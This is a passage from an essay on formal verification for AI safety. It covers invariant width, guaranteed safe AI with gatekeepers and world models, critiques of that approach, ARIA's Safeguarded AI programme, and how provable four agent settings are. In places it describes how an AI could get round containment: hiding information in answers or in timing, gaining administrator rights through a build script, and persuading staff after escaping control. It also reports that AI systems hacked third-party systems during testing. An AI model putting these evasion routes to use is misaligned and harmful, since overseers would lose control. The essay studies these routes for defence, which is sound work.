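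By this measure, the million-bit shift register has width 1, because each clause follows from the one before it. Width therefore doesn't depend on the number of state variables. Padon and colleagues built a prototype that searches only for proofs of width 1 and tried it on distributed protocols, including versions of Paxos, which lets computers agree on a value. They see the results as some evidence that narrow proofs suit such protocols.

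A large width doesn't always make a proof hard. The clauses for the 1,000-bit token ring depend on each other in one large circle, so their width is 1,000, but the proof is easy because each clause needs only one other. The number of other facts that each fact needs may be a better guide to difficulty. When that number is small, *H-Houdini* can take advantage of it by splitting one large check into many small ones. The speculation proof that succeeded only on TinyBOOM needed long facts connecting different parts of the processor, which leave less room for such splitting.

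In *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants*, Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues give a condition under which one interpolation-based search is provably efficient. This "fence condition" requires every state just outside the invariant, meaning one bit change away from a state inside it, to lead to a bad state within a few steps. In the 1,000-bit ring, any neighbouring pair of 1s reaches the forbidden position within 999 steps. In the 64-bit even counter, the state 9 is just outside the invariant, but the counter takes 2^63 − 1 steps to get from 9 to 7. IC3 can still find that invariant if it drops the right literals, so the condition is sufficient for an efficient search but not necessary.

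Both measures can give a poor score to a system that people have proved safe, so they don't simply restate whether a proof succeeded. But they require a known invariant, so an engineer can't use them to decide whether to attempt a proof. The evidence that the number of state variables doesn't set the limit is stronger than the evidence for any particular account of structure.

### Cases chosen because they can be proved

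The cases are also a biased sample. The seL4 developers designed their kernel for verification, the results for 123 libraries list only the successes, and the Tether experiments include only runs that Tether could model. Successful proofs are also more likely to be published than failed ones.

This bias doesn't affect the conclusion that large systems can have short invariants, because one example proves it. The hash register also shows that a small system can be too hard for every known method, if SHA-256 is as hard to invert as people believe. But we can't estimate from this sample what share of large systems have usable structure.

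RISCV-Formal's processor checks are less selective, because the framework's developers wrote them to test processors in general and CIll's developers ran the same kind of checks on each design. Across the three processors, conventional tools and CIll together proved 189 of 222 checks, or 85%. All 33 unproved checks were on SERV, which executes instructions one bit at a time. Even this figure depends on the choice of three small processors and on replacing multiplication and division with simpler operations.

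Designers can also create structure, but this can reduce performance. seL4's designers accepted slower responses to interrupts to keep its invariants manageable. Of the two defences against speculative leaks on BOOM, the one that was easier to prove slowed programs more.

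## Whether AI agents' surroundings have the needed structure

The designers of seL4 could simplify their kernel until the proof was manageable. Most of what an AI agent can affect, such as remote services, machinery and other people, has no single designer, and little of it was designed with a proof in mind. Researchers disagree about how much anyone can prove about an agent in such surroundings.

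### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. A "gatekeeper" built from these components checks each action before it reaches the world and blocks any that it can't show to be acceptable.

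In the terms of the earlier sections, the world model supplies Init and T, the specification supplies the property P, and an inductive invariant is one kind of proof that the verifier could check. None of these has to describe the AI's internals, which matters because Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that proofs treating a model's floating-point numbers as exact real numbers would be irrelevant to the real system. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely agree and don't propose to prove facts about the weights of large models.

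They also limit the approach to AI systems that are too dangerous to use without containment but that could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI that could do this might find an effect that the world model leaves out, and the proof would not cover it.

### Bounds instead of exact predictions

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The tool did not guarantee a successful landing, or even rule out a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

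Supporters reply that a world model only has to allow everything that could happen, not predict exactly what will. If W stands for the world's real behaviour, this condition is W ⇒ T. Together with consecution, it implies that real steps preserve the invariant. A program can check consecution, but nobody has a formula for W, so people can't prove W ⇒ T and have to support it with science and testing.

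Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows at 100 cm. The valve lets the level rise by at most 5 cm a minute and takes two minutes to close. A simple backup controller can take over and close it. A monitor measures the level every minute. If the level is at most 85 cm, the AI has control for the next minute. Otherwise the backup takes over until the level is back down to 85 cm.

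The level is then at most 90 cm whenever the AI's minute ends. If the backup takes over then, the level rises at most 10 cm more while the valve closes, so the tank never overflows. The argument doesn't depend on how much water people use or what the AI is trying to do. If the gauge can read up to 2 cm too low, engineers can lower the threshold to 83 cm.

Supporters call a general version of this arrangement a black-box simplex architecture. The proof about the AI has to cover only a step or two at a time, because it just has to show that the backup could still recover.

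Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. For the tank, moving the problem still helps a great deal, because engineers can test a few facts about a valve and a gauge but can't test every plan an AI might have. The proof fails if the valve sticks or if the tank has a second inlet missing from the model. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes such limits as the conditions that make formal evidence meaningful, provided that other people can inspect them.

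It is unclear whether useful bounds exist for most of the world. A model in which anything can happen covers reality, but no interesting property follows from it. Tightening the model makes more properties provable but also makes it more likely to leave out something real. Critics ask how anyone could put useful bounds on human psychology. Supporters concede much of this point and don't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots or to suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They consider electrical grids and supply chains more promising.

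Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the world's current state. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Supporters answer that a bound, unlike an exact prediction, needs only a range of starting values. This works if the range stays narrow. If errors double at every step, an uncertainty of one millimetre grows to more than a kilometre in 20 steps. The tank avoids this because the monitor remeasures the level every minute. Supporters accept that the approach is a poor fit for systems dominated by chaotic behaviour.

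They also propose that monitors compare observations with the world model and switch to a backup when the two disagree. The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, so monitoring is useful even though critics have objected that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. However, the backup may depend on the same assumption that failed, as when it works by closing the valve and the valve is stuck.

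Some specifications limit the probability of harm instead of excluding it, and these guarantees weaken as a run gets longer. If each action causes harm with a probability of at most one in a million, the simplest bound on the probability of harm over n actions is n in a million. For an agent taking 10,000 actions a day, that bound reaches 100% after 100 days. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. An inductive invariant needs no such time limit, as long as the model stays accurate.

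### Deciding which harm to rule out

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should make only what has been proven safe. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

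Supporters answer that a proof could cover a much narrower claim, such as that the machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. That is a property of the machine's software, although it wouldn't stop a customer from ordering fragments and joining them elsewhere.

They also suggest a test for new viruses. For each protein that a virus encodes and each protein on the surface of human cells, a program would model whether the pair could let the virus into the cell. If no pair could, the virus could not infect a person. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. But the program would only have to model small patches of cell membrane, about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a whole body.

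This is a good example of replacing a prediction with a bound, but nobody has shown that the bound is correct. Pairs could miss proteins that only work in combination, and a sequence can do harm without infecting anyone as a virus. Dickson mentions, for example, inserting DNA directly into cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Other harms are hard even to define. A rule against false images would allow a genuine photograph, which can still mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Whether it misleads depends on who sees it and what they already believe, and no world model has state variables for either.

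### AI help and proofs about real machines

Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems but not with the earlier work of modelling and specification. Dickson argued that major help with the most serious threats would come only from superintelligence, which would be too late. A commenter under the article, apparently Omohundro, cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

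The prediction about theorem proving was right, and large numbers of proofs about software have begun to appear, as Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries show. Dickson's distinction has also held up. Those proofs relied on a description of a processor that people had to trust, and Tolmach and Klaus found language models much less reliable at modelling real systems. No equivalent description exists for a human body or a city. Still, a model of a system can be worth building before anyone proves anything with it, because developers can use it as a reference for generating tests, as Tolmach and Klaus point out.

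A correct proof may still describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a machine's circuits match those in the proof, or how the user of an online chatbot could know which system is answering. Supporters suggest combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. Dickson expects buyers would also need intensive, continuing physical inspections.

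### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme based on these ideas since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In May 2026, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, set out a different plan in *Safeguarded AI*.

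Ammann writes that international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Because AI had also advanced faster than expected, ARIA redirected £18 million in planned funding from fine-tuning AI models to tools that let many AI agents build and check formal models.

One goal is a common modelling language for systems that mix software, physics and chance. It has to represent uncertainty whether or not the probabilities are known. A specification in this language might limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. For systems controlled by neural networks, ARIA is interested in neural certificates, which include Lyapunov functions found by training. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that proves a system is stable by decreasing as the system runs, much as the total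 future cost did for the linear-quadratic regulator. A smaller trusted program checks the trained function.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the systems are mostly software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of them, Keystone, which involves Imperial College London and EPFL. Its researchers want to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. If that software failed to isolate customers from each other, it could expose one customer's queries to another. seL4's confidentiality proof addresses a similar problem.

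Energy, transport, industrial control and medical devices are later targets. Ammann lists several open questions, including how quickly formal methods can expand beyond cybersecurity and how much the results depend on AI agents being reliable. Another is how someone who didn't produce a proof can tell that it applies to the system, which was Dickson's objection. The programme ends in 2027, so most of the evidence about physical systems isn't available yet.

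### Four places where agents work

Both sides agree that software is easier to model than people, but that leaves most agents somewhere in between. The table compares four settings.

| | Code sandbox | Company cloud account | Open web | Laboratory or plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the transition relation known exactly? | Yes at the boundary, and the model can allow anything inside | For permissions, but only partly for services | No | No, but some parts have reliable bounds |
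| Does the model include every channel? | Nearly, if there is no network | Only if someone finds the indirect routes | No | No |
| Can "bad" be defined on the state? | For data that leaves, but not for harmful code | For access, but not for misuse of permitted access | For the agent's requests, but not for their effects | For pressures and levels, but rarely for biology |
| Can other parties change the rules? | Only the operator | The provider and other employees | Anyone who runs a site | Staff, suppliers and intruders |
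| Can designers simplify it? | Freely | Within the provider's options | Only the agent's access | Often, with physical safeguards |

**Code sandbox.** A sandbox is the easiest of the four settings because a containment proof can ignore most of what happens inside. The formal model can let the agent's programs change any file or memory they have access to, as seL4's model does. Only the boundary needs exact rules, and designers can make it small, but they also have to build it correctly. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third-party systems during testing, so those tests evidently left a route to the outside.

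The agent's answer is also a channel, and designers can't remove it without making the sandbox useless. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI worry that an AI could hide information in an answer that looks harmless. They propose accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit per task. If 1,023 answers were acceptable, it could convey ten bits, because declining would be the 1,024th choice. The AI could convey more through how long it takes to answer, so the gatekeeper would have to release answers on a fixed schedule.

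Most programming tasks have too many acceptable programs for this limit to be practical. Proving things about the program itself is more promising, but such a proof covers only the properties someone has specified.

The permissions in a company's cloud account follow exact rules, and invariants about them can be simple. Suppose we want to prove that an agent never gets administrator rights. The agent may lack those rights now, but this fact may not be inductive, because the agent might be able to act as a second identity that can edit permissions. A stronger statement is that no identity the agent can act as, directly or through a chain of others, can change permissions. None of the agent's actions can then alter the permissions, so the invariant still holds after each one. A program can check the invariant by following the chains, even for an account with 100,000 identities.

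The invariant covers only the routes in the model. If the agent can edit a build script that an automatic service runs with administrator rights, it can change permissions without acting as an administrator. We can add this route to the model, but only if someone knows about it. Other employees can also change the permissions, so every change needs a check before it takes effect, like the check OpenShell's prover makes against a fixed ceiling.

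The cloud provider could verify more of this than its customers can. An opinion article in Defense One (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services applies mathematical reasoning to its own infrastructure. But programs in the account usually depend on services from other companies. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, argues that modern programs belong to systems spread across organisations that don't share code, so nobody can verify them perfectly without dangerous simplifications. Saxe adds that some security bugs are easy to recognise, but finding others requires knowing what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what.

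On the open web, people outside a company usually don't know what its servers do with a request, and the company can change this at any time. We can accurately model a website as something that may respond in any way at all. With this model, we can still prove facts about what the agent sends, such as that it never contacts a site on a blocklist, but we can't prove what happens after it sends a request.

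Even "the agent only reads" is difficult to guarantee. By convention, a GET request asks for a page without changing anything, but nothing forces a site to follow the convention, so opening a link might confirm an order or delete an account. Websites can also contain text written to manipulate the agent. A proof that allows the agent to choose any action already covers such manipulation, but it doesn't model the responses of people who may read what the agent writes and act on it.

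**Laboratory or plant.** Physical settings vary more than the other three. The water tank has reliable bounds and a clear definition of "bad", while an experiment with a new virus may have neither. Industrial plants often have physical safeguards, such as a relief valve that opens at a set pressure whatever the software does. These can shorten the invariant, because the proof can rely on the valve instead of the whole control system.

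A workshop at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory in August 2026 considered using formal methods to set guaranteed boundaries for AI in critical infrastructure, according to INL's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026). Dickson thinks verifying the software in power plants and water treatment works is worthwhile, but doesn't expect guarantees about the plants themselves.

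The engineering bounds assume that nobody is trying to break them. A model of a steel beam describes how the beam bends under load, but a saboteur can invalidate it by changing how a factory makes the steel. Supporters accept that world models would have to include such attacks, which would make the models larger and less certain.

The four settings differ more in who controls them than in size. A sandbox may contain millions of files and still have a simple boundary, for the same reason that Tether's invariant about secrets doesn't get longer with more files. The web is hard because other people write its rules and can change them. Many agents work in several settings at once, and a coding agent with cloud credentials and web access has the channels of all three. We can still prove that it never uploads a labelled file, because that property concerns the boundary, but we can't prove that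 its actions will have no harmful effects beyond it.

### Redesigning surroundings so that proofs work

If existing surroundings lack structure, people could build new ones that have it, as the developers of seL4 and Hyperkernel did for kernels. There is some evidence that this works outside a computer. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In it, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. The proofs covered the software, not the flight, so they are consistent with Dickson's claim about physical guarantees, but they did remove a way for attackers to take over the aircraft.

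RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies the same reasoning to the buildings where AI models run. It proposes a data centre divided into strictly separated parts. One-way links, which physically can't carry data backwards, connect some of these parts, and formally verified protocols control other exchanges. A one-way link suits a proof very well because the transition relation contains no step in the other direction. The design limits connectivity and keeps the software fixed. An operator might accept these limits to protect a valuable model from foreign governments, but they would rule out much of what people want agents to do, such as install new software or look things up online.

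The same trade applies to each of the four settings. An agent with a saved copy of the web doesn't have to deal with unknown servers, but the copy goes out of date and the agent can't book or buy anything. Plant operators can restrict an AI to suggesting valve settings within a proven range, which may reduce performance very little if the best settings are nearly always in that range. Kernel users gave up some speed but kept a general-purpose system, whereas the features that make a proof about an agent difficult are often the ones that make the agent useful.

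Hatfield-Dodds raises a related problem for proposals to use AI only to build verified tools. Such tools won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will still want less restricted systems. People can also easily turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, carrying out the answer automatically, and repeating. A proof about one restricted system doesn't prevent other people from running unrestricted ones.

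Critics have asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Supporters reply that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage if the same methods can produce all of them. In the thesis, Ammann looks for applications that could each be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but does not estimate that fraction.

ARIA's new emphasis on resilience partly avoids the trade-off, because it involves verifying the systems an agent might attack rather than restricting the agent. The owners of a power grid know its software and can redesign it, even if they know nothing about the agent. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that the threat of superintelligence could justify far more of this hardening than ordinary attackers would. The hardening might make it more difficult for an AI that had escaped its developers' control to take over, but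 it would not stop the AI from persuading an employee with legitimate access to act on its behalf.
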